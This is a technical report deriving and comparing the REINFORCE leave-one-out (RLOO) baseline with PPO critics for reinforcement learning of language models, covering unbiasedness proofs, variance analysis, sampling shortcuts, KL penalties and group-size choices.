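# Leave-One-Out Baselines for Reinforcement Learning of Language Models, Compared with PPO Critics

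## Learning from one reward at the end of a response

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to improve a language model after its initial training on ordinary text. The model answers questions, a program or a second model scores the answers, and a training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Often the model gets only one score, after the answer is complete, which is little feedback for a long answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that models that reason in writing produce answers of 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

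A high score on an easy question means less than the same score on a hard one, so the algorithm needs an estimate of what score to expect. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) gets this estimate from the scores of other answers that the model gave to the same question. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which much of the early work on tuning chatbots used, usually trains a second neural network, the critic, to predict the score. Both methods build on REINFORCE, a formula that Ronald Williams published in 1992.

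### The setting

A *prompt* is the text that the model receives. The model continues it one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one according to those probabilities. A complete output, including any written reasoning, is a *response*. Researchers call the model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, the *policy*. Because sampling is random, the same prompt gives different responses, some right and some wrong.

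In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution and return a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. In preference tuning, which aims for answers people like, the reward comes from a network trained on human judgments and need not be 0 or 1. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) describes the usual setup for preference tuning, in which only the token that ends the response receives this reward and the other tokens receive only a penalty for deviating from the original model. In both cases the reward is *sparse*, meaning that feedback on the response's quality comes only once, at the end.

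### The REINFORCE gradient

Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The expected reward on that prompt is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, this is simply the policy's success rate on the prompt. Training should move $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, which is the gradient of $J$. The reward for a particular response does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

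$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, since the number of possible responses is astronomical. The chain rule offers a way round. Because $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, it is possible to replace $\nabla\pi$ by $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and the sum becomes an average over responses that the policy itself produces:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

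The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, called the *score* of the response, is the direction in parameter space that makes this response more likely. This report uses "score" only in this sense. To update the model, we sample a response, multiply its score by its reward, and take a small step in the resulting direction. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such updates follow the gradient on average, and also considered the case in which a single reward arrives at the end of an episode of several steps. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents REINFORCE, RLOO and the related method GRPO as different finite-sample estimates of this gradient, with GRPO also rescaling each prompt's contribution.

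### Subtracting a baseline

The score has a useful property, which is that its average under the policy is zero. The proof takes one line, because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

A policy with only two possible responses illustrates this. It gives the right response with probability $p$, and its single parameter is the log-odds of doing so. The score is $1-p$ for the right response and $-p$ for the wrong one, so its average is $p(1-p)-(1-p)p=0$.

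It follows that subtracting a number $b$ from every reward leaves the average gradient where it was:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]-b\cdot 0.$$

Such a number is a *baseline*. It may depend on the prompt or on the history of training, but not on the response whose score it multiplies, because a number that depended on that response could not be taken outside the average. Williams imposed this independence condition in 1992. In *Shrinking the Variance*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that the result still holds when each response has its own baseline, as long as each baseline is independent of its response. RLOO relies on this when it uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline for each response.

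The theorem holds for many baselines. Williams acknowledged that his analysis gave no basis for choosing among them, although researchers generally believed that a running estimate of the reward helped. Baselines differ in how much noise they leave in the gradient estimate.

### Why the raw estimate is noisy

The *bias* of an estimate is the error in its average, which stays however many samples one takes. *Variance* is the scatter of individual estimates around that average, and more samples reduce it. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) consider bias more pernicious, since it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data. The REINFORCE estimate has no bias, with or without a valid baseline, but its variance is high.

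If the policy always answers a prompt correctly, every sampled response earns a reward of 1 and the true gradient is zero. Without a baseline, however, each sample's gradient estimate is the gradient of that response's log-probability. These estimates average to zero over many samples, but a training batch contains only a few, so they add random noise to the parameter update. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the reward makes every estimate exactly zero.

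Prompts in a real batch differ in difficulty, and here the choice of baseline begins to matter. Zeng and colleagues start from a simple identity. If $\mu$ is the expected reward on a prompt, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(r)+(b-\mu)^2.$$

The left side is the average squared size of the number that multiplies the score. As long as right and wrong responses have scores of similar size, the noise in the gradient rises and falls with it. Here it is for an easy and a hard prompt:

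| Success rate on the prompt | No baseline | Baseline of 0.5 for every prompt | Baseline equal to the prompt's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

On the easy prompt, a baseline equal to the success rate cuts the figure tenfold. On the hard prompt it barely helps, because most raw rewards are already 0. Using a single average for the whole batch (middle column) makes the hard prompt noisier than using no baseline, since 0.5 is far from the reward the policy can expect there. This is the reason to estimate the expected reward separately for each prompt.

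The expected reward is not quite the best possible baseline. The best baseline also weights each response by the squared size of its score, but Zeng and colleagues note that researchers usually ignore this weighting because it takes a lot of computation. In the two-response policy above, with a success rate of 90%, the right response has a much smaller score than the wrong one, so the baseline with the least variance is 0.1, far from the expected reward of 0.9. A language model has countless right and wrong responses to a prompt, with no such built-in imbalance between their scores, so the expected reward is a more reasonable approximation there.

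No baseline can remove all the noise in the gradient. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) splits the gradient's variance into two parts, one from sampling responses to a given prompt and one from which prompts are in the batch. A baseline doesn't change the average gradient for each prompt, so it can only reduce the variance from sampling responses.

### One action or many

So far the whole response has counted as a single action, for which the policy receives one reward. The response can also be treated as a sequence of actions, one per token, where the *state* at each step is the prompt plus the tokens written so far.

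The second view lets us evaluate partial responses. The *value function* gives the true expected final reward from any point in a response if the policy continues from there. The *advantage* of an action is how much higher the expected reward is after that action than before the policy chose it. Appending a token is deterministic, so when the only reward comes at the end, a token's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it.

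Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, so the value at the prompt is 0.5. A good substitution raises the value to 0.8, an advantage of 0.3. An arithmetic error then lowers it to 0.1, an advantage of −0.7. The response ends with a wrong answer and a reward of 0, an advantage of −0.1. The three advantages add up to −0.5, which is also the final reward minus the value at the prompt. When the whole response is treated as one action, its advantage is this same −0.5.

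The two views meet in the gradient. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum, and for any one advantage $A$

$$A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. If every token receives the same advantage, treating the whole response as one action gives the same gradient as treating each token as an action. This equality depends on summing the token terms. Many implementations instead divide the sum by the response's length, which gives each token of a short response more weight than each token of a long one. Lambert points out that this division is absent from the formal derivation.

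The views differ when tokens receive different advantages, as they are meant to in PPO with a critic. Even then, the target is the same average gradient. Schulman and colleagues list the total reward and the true token advantage among several weights that produce it, and observe that using the advantage gives close to the lowest possible variance. But the true advantage is unknown, and estimating it can introduce bias.

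Researchers disagree about whether the finer view is worth having. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that it is unnecessary in preference tuning because no partial response earns a real reward and each new state follows automatically from the token chosen, so the problem reduces to one choice per prompt. These facts imply that the one-action view loses nothing on average, but the value can still change within a response. In the worked example above, it fell from 0.8 to 0.1 in a single step.

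### Reusing responses: the probability ratio and clipping

The gradient formula assumes that the responses come from the current policy. Generating text is slow, so in practice engineers often take several update steps on one batch, or let generation run on separate machines while training continues. The data are then *off-policy*: an older version of the policy wrote them. PPO corrects for this with a *probability ratio*, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one,

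$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

and then caps what a change in that ratio can earn, which is known as *clipping*. If $A_t$ is the token's estimated advantage, PPO maximises $A_t\min(\rho_t,\,1+\varepsilon)$ when $A_t$ is positive and $A_t\max(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon)$ when it is negative. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%. A token that has moved the wrong way still receives its full correction. Clipping takes away the incentive for large changes but sets no hard limit on them, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses.

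How much clipping matters depends on how stale the data are. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained small networks from scratch on seven simulated robot tasks, reusing each batch many times. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, training averaged 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 without clipping. Ahmadian and colleagues, who started from already competent language models, found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average and that removing it did no harm. Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* that if training makes only one update on each fresh batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping never acts.

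Clipping is also separate from the choice of baseline. An engineer can use clipping with RLOO or train a critic without it, so an experiment that compares "PPO" with "RLOO" may change both the baseline and the clipping.

### Where the expected reward comes from

The value function is the natural baseline, but it is unknown and changes whenever the policy does. There are two broad ways to approximate it. One is to sample several responses to each prompt and average their rewards. This needs no second network, and the estimate always reflects the policy that generated the responses. But it is imprecise with few samples, and Zeng and colleagues report that even industrial training runs often use 16 or fewer responses per prompt. For a fixed total number of responses, sampling more per prompt also means using fewer prompts. The average also estimates the value only at the start of a response,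 so it doesn't show where in the response things went wrong.

The other way is to train a critic to predict the final reward. The critic can make a prediction at every token of a single response, without other responses to the same prompt, and what it learns on one prompt can help it on others. But training then has to maintain another large network, whose weights alone take up about 14 gigabytes at seven billion parameters, by Lambert's figures. If the method uses the critic's later predictions in place of the final reward, the critic's errors bias the gradient.

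## How the leave-one-out baseline works and why it is unbiased

Suppose the policy gives $k$ responses to one prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the other $k-1$:

$$b_i=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j .$$

With $s_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ for the score of response $i$, the RLOO estimate of the gradient on that prompt is

$$\hat g=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k (r_i-b_i)\,s_i .$$

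The difference $A_i=r_i-b_i$ is the estimated advantage of response $i$. The formula needs at least two responses per prompt.

### One update, step by step

An appendix to *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) sets out the procedure for a language model:

1. Draw a batch of $B$ prompts and sample $k$ responses to each from the current policy.
2. Compute the reward of every complete response.
3. For each response, average the other $k-1$ rewards and subtract the result from the response's own reward.
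4. Treat these advantages as fixed numbers, so that the software that computes gradients does not differentiate through them.
5. Add up the log-probabilities of all tokens in each response and take a gradient step that lowers the loss

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{Bk}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The next update starts again with fresh responses from the changed policy.

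If only the first of four responses is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The right response has a baseline of 0, the average of the other three rewards, and so an advantage of 1. Each wrong response has a baseline of (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3 and so an advantage of −1/3. The update raises the probability of the right response and lowers that of each wrong one, giving each wrong response a third of the weight. With three right responses and one wrong, the advantages would be 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and −1. The rarer outcome always has the larger advantage in absolute value. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

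The same advantages can be computed from the mean reward of the whole group. Here that mean is 1/4, the deviations from it are 3/4 and −1/4, and multiplying them by $k/(k-1)=4/3$ gives 1 and −1/3 again. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes this form as slightly more convenient to implement.

### Why the estimate is right on average

The average of $r_i s_i$ is the true gradient, as in plain REINFORCE. It remains to show that subtracting the baseline changes nothing on average, which means that $b_i s_i$ must average to zero. Since $b_i$ is an average of the other rewards, it is enough to check one of them. For $j\neq i$,

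$$\mathbb E[r_j\,s_i]=\mathbb E[r_j]\;\mathbb E[s_i]=\mathbb E[r_j]\cdot 0=0 .$$

The proof holds for any $k\ge 2$. Even with $k=2$, when the baseline is a single reward and therefore a very poor guess at the success rate, the gradient estimate is unbiased. The proof depends on three premises.

**The responses are independent given the prompt**, which lets the average of the product split into a product of averages. They only need to be independent once whatever the group shares is fixed. *Cord* (2026), a decoding method for language models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, samples several sets of decoding coefficients per prompt while the whole group shares all other randomness. The proof still holds because the coefficients are independent once the shared randomness is fixed. By the same argument, a trainer could add a randomly chosen worked example to a prompt,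 provided that all $k$ responses are generated with the same one.

**The baseline leaves out the response it is applied to.** If it were instead the mean of the whole group, it would contain $r_i/k$, and the average of $r_i s_i/k$ is $1/k$ of the true gradient. Subtracting that baseline would therefore leave $(k-1)/k$ of the gradient on average, the factor given by Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*. The steps would be 25% too short for $k=4$ and about 6% too short for $k=16$. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that a larger learning rate corrects this bias exactly, so it is harmless if every prompt gets the same number of responses. Otherwise the factor differs between prompts, and no single learning rate corrects it.

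**No gradient passes through the advantage.** This premise holds automatically when a program checks the answer, because the reward is just a number. It matters when the reward contains the policy's own probabilities, as it does with the KL penalty discussed below, because a gradient could then pass through them.

An algorithm's name is not enough to identify the baseline a run used. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) call their method GRPO, but they subtract a leave-one-out baseline, the average reward of the 31 other responses, and then divide by the group's standard deviation. The proof that the leave-one-out baseline is unbiased does not cover this division, because the standard deviation depends on the response's own reward.

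### Only differences within a group count

An advantage in RLOO is an average of comparisons, since

$$r_i-b_i=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(r_i-r_j).$$

Put this into the estimator and every pair of responses turns up twice, once as $(r_i-r_j)s_i$ and once as $(r_j-r_i)s_j$. Adding the two gives $(r_i-r_j)(s_i-s_j)$, so the estimator is an average over all pairs:

$$\hat g=\binom{k}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(r_i-r_j)(s_i-s_j).$$

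Zhou and colleagues prove this identity and use it to show that the estimator is a U-statistic. In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 there are six pairs. The three pairs of wrong responses contribute nothing. Each of the other three contributes $\tfrac12(s_1-s_j)$, so the average over all six is $\tfrac14 s_1-\tfrac1{12}(s_2+s_3+s_4)$, the same result that the advantages 1 and −1/3 give.

The pairwise form shows that RLOO learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. If a reward model scores every response to a prompt three points too high, the update does not change, because the error cancels in each difference. For the same reason, if rewards depend only on correctness, the policy learns nothing from a prompt whose four sampled responses are all correct or all incorrect. The advantage of a correct response therefore depends on the other three, and is largest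 when they are all incorrect.

### Where the estimator came from

Before it was used on language models, the estimator arose in variational inference, where researchers fit a simple probability distribution to a complicated one and need the same kind of gradient. Salimans and Knowles (2014) observed in *On Using Control Variates with Stochastic Approximation for Variational Bayes* that the gradient of an average is the covariance between the score and the quantity being averaged. They estimated it with the ordinary sample covariance. This is the same estimator as RLOO, because centring the scores, as they did, gives the same sum as centring the rewards. In a toy problem with 50 samples, it reduced the mean squared error relative to using no baseline from 0.52 to 0.32 in one setting and from 2.26 to 0.83 in another.

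Mnih and Rezende (2016), in *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives*, arrived at the idea while working on a different problem. Their objective was the logarithm of an average over several samples, so all samples in a set shared one learning signal and a good sample got no more credit than a bad one. They gave each sample its own baseline, computed from the others. Their proof holds the other samples fixed, so anything computed from them is a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient.

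In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) used the plain average reward as the baseline, as RLOO does today. They trained a network on the travelling-salesman problem, finding short round trips through 20 points, with shorter tours earning higher rewards. They compared sampling several tours per problem, and using them as baselines for one another, with sampling a single tour per problem. For a single tour, the baseline came either from the rest of the batch or from an extra tour that the network built by always choosing the most likely next point. Sampling several tours reached the same performance with less data, and the network had to encode each problem only once.

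They also tried sampling *without replacement*, which never produces the same tour twice, and this improved training further. Such samples are dependent, so the method has to reweight them, and the low-variance weights used in 2019 were biased. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020) derived an unbiased version in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*. It beat ordinary leave-one-out on the travelling-salesman task with the same total number of tours. The method helps more when duplicates are common. On an image model with 100 possible hidden codes, the logarithm of the gradient's variance was 6.29, against 6.65 for ordinary leave-one-out. With $10^{20}$ possible codes, the figures were 7.05 and 7.06. Long responses from a language model resemble the second case, since exact repeats are rare.

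*Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) uses the name RLOO, and Ahmadian and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2024.

### Practices that change the average

Sampling is the most compute-intensive part of training, so engineers try to sample less or keep only the useful results. Many of these shortcuts affect the assumptions of the proof. We can calculate their effects using the two-response policy from the discussion of baselines, which is right with probability $p$. Its true gradient is $p(1-p)$, and every pair of one right and one wrong response contributes exactly ½.

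The table gives the average RLOO estimate divided by the true gradient, for groups of up to four responses. If the two figures in a row are equal, the practice scales every prompt's gradient by the same factor, which a different learning rate can correct. If they differ, some prompts get more weight than they should, and changing the learning rate can't fix this.

| Practice | Success rate 50% | Success rate 10% |
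|---|---|---|
| Plain RLOO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Use the whole group's mean as the baseline | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Discard groups with equal rewards and draw new prompts (half of each kind) | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Resample the same prompt until the rewards differ | 1.14 | 2.91 |
| Delete repeated responses | 1.75 | 1.91 |
| Sample two responses, and two more only if both are wrong | 1.21 | 1.44 |

Removing duplicate responses makes a rare response count as much as a common one. The error is largest when responses are sampled without replacement. Two draws from the two-response policy then always give one right and one wrong response, so the uncorrected estimate is always ½, even at a success rate of 99%, where the true gradient is about 0.01. Kool and colleagues' unbiased method weights each response by its probability and by a factor that depends on the rest of the set, and it also corrects the baseline.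 In this example, it always returns the true gradient, $p(1-p)$. In a model with many parameters, uncorrected deletion can also turn a single prompt's gradient in a wrong direction, an effect that does not appear in this one-parameter example. Without the weights, keeping duplicates is better.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, chooses groups after seeing their rewards. It samples more prompts than it needs and keeps only groups that contain both right and wrong responses, as *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes. Under RLOO, the discarded groups would have contributed zero to the gradient, so replacing them with new prompts only divides the average gradient by the share of groups kept, a single factor for the whole batch. That share changes as the policy improves, so the effective learning rate drifts. Leaving the discarded groups' places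 empty avoids this drift. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) proves that removing individual responses with zero advantage likewise leaves the expected gradient unchanged if one still divides by the original group size.

Resampling the *same* prompt until its group is mixed makes the gradient too large, especially for prompts with low success rates. A prompt with a 10% success rate yields a mixed group of four about a third of the time, so its gradient comes out almost three times too large, while a prompt at 50% is hardly affected. Stopping rules that depend on rewards have a similar effect. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* proposes a method that samples in stages and stops once a correct response appears, much like the last row of the table. If every response is wrong, the method replaces one with an older correct response to the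 same prompt, when it has one. The current policy did not write that response, and the algorithm picked it because it was correct, so the proof no longer applies to the group.

**Dropping the slowest responses.** The temptation is easy to understand, since the long tail of slow responses can take nearly half of the generation time, according to *Seer* (2025). But slow responses are mostly long ones, and length often goes with difficulty or with care. If training drops every response beyond some cutoff, the kept responses are still independent, but they come from a different distribution, and their scores no longer average to zero. What RLOO then estimates is

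$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\big[r\mid \text{the response finished in time}\big].$$

If long responses to a prompt are right 80% of the time and short ones 20%, the policy would gain most from writing long responses more often, but training only on the short ones never teaches it to do so. A trainer who has to cut off long responses can keep them in the group with a reward of 0. The gradient estimate is then unbiased for the stricter goal of answering correctly within the length limit.

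If responses are dropped at random, reweighting the remaining pairs can keep the estimate unbiased. *PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) starts every response, finishes only some of them, and divides each pair's contribution by the probability of finishing both. If each response independently has a one-in-two chance of being finished, each finished pair counts four times. The correction requires every pair to have some chance of being finished, so it doesn't work when the slowest responses are always dropped.

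Postponing long responses is safer than dropping them. *RollPacker* (2025), a scheduling system for reinforcement learning, moves prompts with long responses into separate rounds, and its accuracy curves are nearly identical to those of standard training. The order of responses can still matter temporarily. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that when generation runs without waiting for slow responses, short ones finish first and dominate the early batches, even when no responses are dropped.

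**Reusing old responses.** Responses from an older policy still give an unbiased gradient if each one carries as its weight $w_i$ the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. In the notation used above, the identity that *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{y_i\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[w_i\,r_i\,s_i\big],$$

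which holds as long as the old policy could have produced everything the current one can. The leave-one-out baseline survives as well, because the ratio times the score still averages to zero. It now estimates the old policy's success rate, which costs some precision but adds no bias.

The ratio for a whole response can become very large because it is a product over the response's tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and that one response dominates the batch. PPO's clipped token ratios avoid this, but they bias the gradient. Suppose the two-response policy has moved from a success rate of 50% to 62% since it produced the data. The ratios are 1.24 for the right response and 0.76 for the wrong one. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, clipping removes the gradient from both responses, so the estimate is zero while the true gradient is still 0.24. Clipping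 has no effect on the first update after sampling, so it adds no bias to RLOO there.

### A KL penalty in the reward

Many training runs penalise the policy for drifting from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. One way to apply the penalty is to fold it into the reward:

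$$r_i'=r_i-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets its strength. RLOO then runs as before on $r_i'$.

The penalty changes the goal from the highest reward to the best trade-off between reward and drift from the reference policy. It also lets some groups contribute to the gradient when all their responses are correct. If four correct responses have log-ratios of 4, 0, 0 and 0, and $\beta=0.05$, their penalised rewards are 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, and their advantages are about −0.2, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.07. Without the penalty, all four advantages would be zero; with it, the update moves the policy back towards the reference.

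REINFORCE was derived assuming that the reward for a given response does not depend on $\theta$, but $r_i'$ does. Differentiating the new objective therefore produces an extra term, $-\beta$ times the average of the score $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and that average is zero. So the software can treat the penalty as a constant, and the estimate stays unbiased for the penalised objective. If the code instead differentiates through the advantages in the loss above, the average update gains $\beta$ times the gradient of the policy's entropy, which unintentionally rewards the policy for being more random.

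Other ways of applying the penalty are less safe. Some implementations add an estimate of the divergence to the loss and differentiate it, which usually gives the wrong gradient, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of applying the penalty by training two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems using RLOO with $k=5$. They tested both the log-ratio and a less noisy estimate called K3, which equals $u-1-\log u$ for each token, with $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$.

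| Estimate | Where it enters | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| Log-ratio | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

Putting the log-ratio in the loss fails because its derivative is the score, which averages to zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. K3 in the reward does worse. For a one-token response, its extra term rewards increasing the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy, which may be why training collapsed. K3 in the loss, which GRPO made popular, was stable despite its bias, but the log-ratio in the reward produced better models on both mathematics and science questions outside the training data. These results hold for responses generated by the current policy. Shah and colleagues note that none of the four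 arrangements is unbiased when the responses come from an older policy.

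## How much noise remains, and how many responses to sample

The leave-one-out estimate is right on average, but each update is computed from a single batch, so it includes that batch's noise. A larger group reduces the noise by making the baseline more accurate and by averaging the gradient over more responses. Except in the smallest groups, nearly all of the benefit comes from the averaging.

### A rough baseline costs little

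With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of $p$, a single reward has variance $p(1-p)$. The baseline averages the other $k-1$ rewards in the group, so its variance is $p(1-p)/(k-1)$. The square root of this variance is the baseline's standard error, its typical distance from the true success rate. At $p=0.5$, doubling the group from 8 to 16 responses cuts the standard error only from 0.19 to 0.13.

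An error of 0.13 sounds large for a number between 0 and 1. It does little harm because the reward itself is far noisier. The average squared advantage is the variance of the reward plus the variance of the baseline:

$$\mathbb E\big[(r_i-b_i)^2\big]=p(1-p)+\frac{p(1-p)}{k-1}=p(1-p)\,\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

The first term would remain even if the baseline were the exact success rate. Estimating the baseline from the other responses adds $1/(k-1)$ times that term.

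| Group size $k$ | Standard error of the baseline at $p=0.5$ | Extra variance from not knowing $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.29 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.19 | 14% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 7% |
| 32 | 0.09 | 3% |

Going from 8 to 16 responses halves the variance of the gradient through averaging, and the better baseline removes only a further 7%. Going from 2 to 4, the better baseline alone removes a third. (These figures assume, as before, that right and wrong responses have scores of similar size.)

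### Comparison with an estimator that knows the success rate

Zhou and colleagues make this precise for any bounded reward. Their starting point is the pairwise form of RLOO, which makes it a U-statistic, an average of one function over all pairs in a sample. A standard decomposition splits any U-statistic into uncorrelated parts. With $\mu$ for the expected reward on the prompt, the split for RLOO is

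$$\hat g=\frac1k\sum_i (r_i-\mu)\,s_i\;-\;\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(r_j-\mu)\,s_i .$$

The first sum is the estimate that a trainer would get by using the true expected reward as the baseline. Zhou and colleagues call this the *oracle* estimator. The second sum collects the errors of the $k$ baselines. Each of its terms multiplies two quantities from different responses, and both average to zero, so the sum adds no bias and is uncorrelated with the first. The mean squared errors therefore simply add up:

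$$\mathbb E\|\hat g-g\|^2=\frac{V}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathbb E\|s\|^2+\|g\|^2}{k(k-1)} .$$

Here $g$ is the true gradient on the prompt, $V$ is the variance of the oracle estimate from one response, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward. Zhou and colleagues state only that the second term shrinks like $1/k^2$; squaring the second sum gives the exact constant. Doubling the group from 8 to 16 responses halves the first term and divides the second by more than four.

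The paper tested this on 500 generated arithmetic problems, using three versions of a model with half a billion parameters: the base model, the same model tuned to follow instructions, and the tuned model with worked examples in its prompt. The estimator tested, which the paper labels "GRPO-type", was leave-one-out without division by the standard deviation. Its error was close to the oracle's with 8 responses per problem and almost indistinguishable from it with 32 or 64. Using no baseline gave the largest error for every model and group size.

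The oracle in this result uses one number per prompt, the success rate at the start of the response, so it gives every token in a response the same advantage, as RLOO does. The theorem shows that a better prompt-level baseline would add little. It doesn't show that RLOO matches the best possible critic, because a perfect critic would also account for how the expected reward changes from token to token.

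### More prompts or more responses per prompt

Generating responses is the main cost, so the practical question is how to divide a fixed number of them. With $B$ prompts and $k$ responses to each, Zhou and colleagues write the error of the whole batch's gradient as

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{Bk}+\frac{c_3}{Bk^2}.$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs from one prompt to the next, and only more prompts can reduce that term. The second term is the oracle's sampling noise, and the third comes from the imperfect baseline. If the total $N=Bk$ is fixed, the expression becomes

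$$\frac1N\Big(c_1k+c_2+\frac{c_3}{k}\Big),$$

which is smallest at $k^*=\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. The oracle's sampling noise depends only on the total number of responses and drops out of the choice. What remains is a trade between covering more prompts, which favours small groups, and having a better baseline, which favours large ones. If the success rates were known, $c_3$ would be zero and every response should go to a new prompt. An accurate critic would allow exactly that, and this is one of the stronger arguments for having one.

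The optimum $k^*$ doesn't depend on $N$ or on the length of training, so Zhou and colleagues call it universal for a given model and dataset. The optimum is also shallow. At half or double $k^*$, the part of the error that depends on $k$ is only 25% above its minimum, and the constant $c_2$ makes the relative difference in total error even smaller. The theorem gives an upper bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, using worst-case constants and assuming an unlimited supply of prompts.

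Their training runs used GRPO. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 1,024 responses per update, divided into groups of 4 to 128, and repeated each setting five times. Groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint from step 300 on, but most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model once per setting, with these final accuracies in percent:

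| Responses per update | $k=4$ | $k=8$ | $k=16$ | $k=32$ | $k=64$ | $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| 2,048 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| 4,096 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.6 |

The best size is 64 in the first two rows and 128 in the third, a shift that Zhou and colleagues attribute to the limited number of prompts in the dataset. However, the first row falls, rises, falls and rises again by one to three points, which no smooth law would produce, so the noise between runs is about as large as the effect. These results are consistent with a broad optimum somewhere in the tens of responses, but they are too noisy to show that the optimum is universal.

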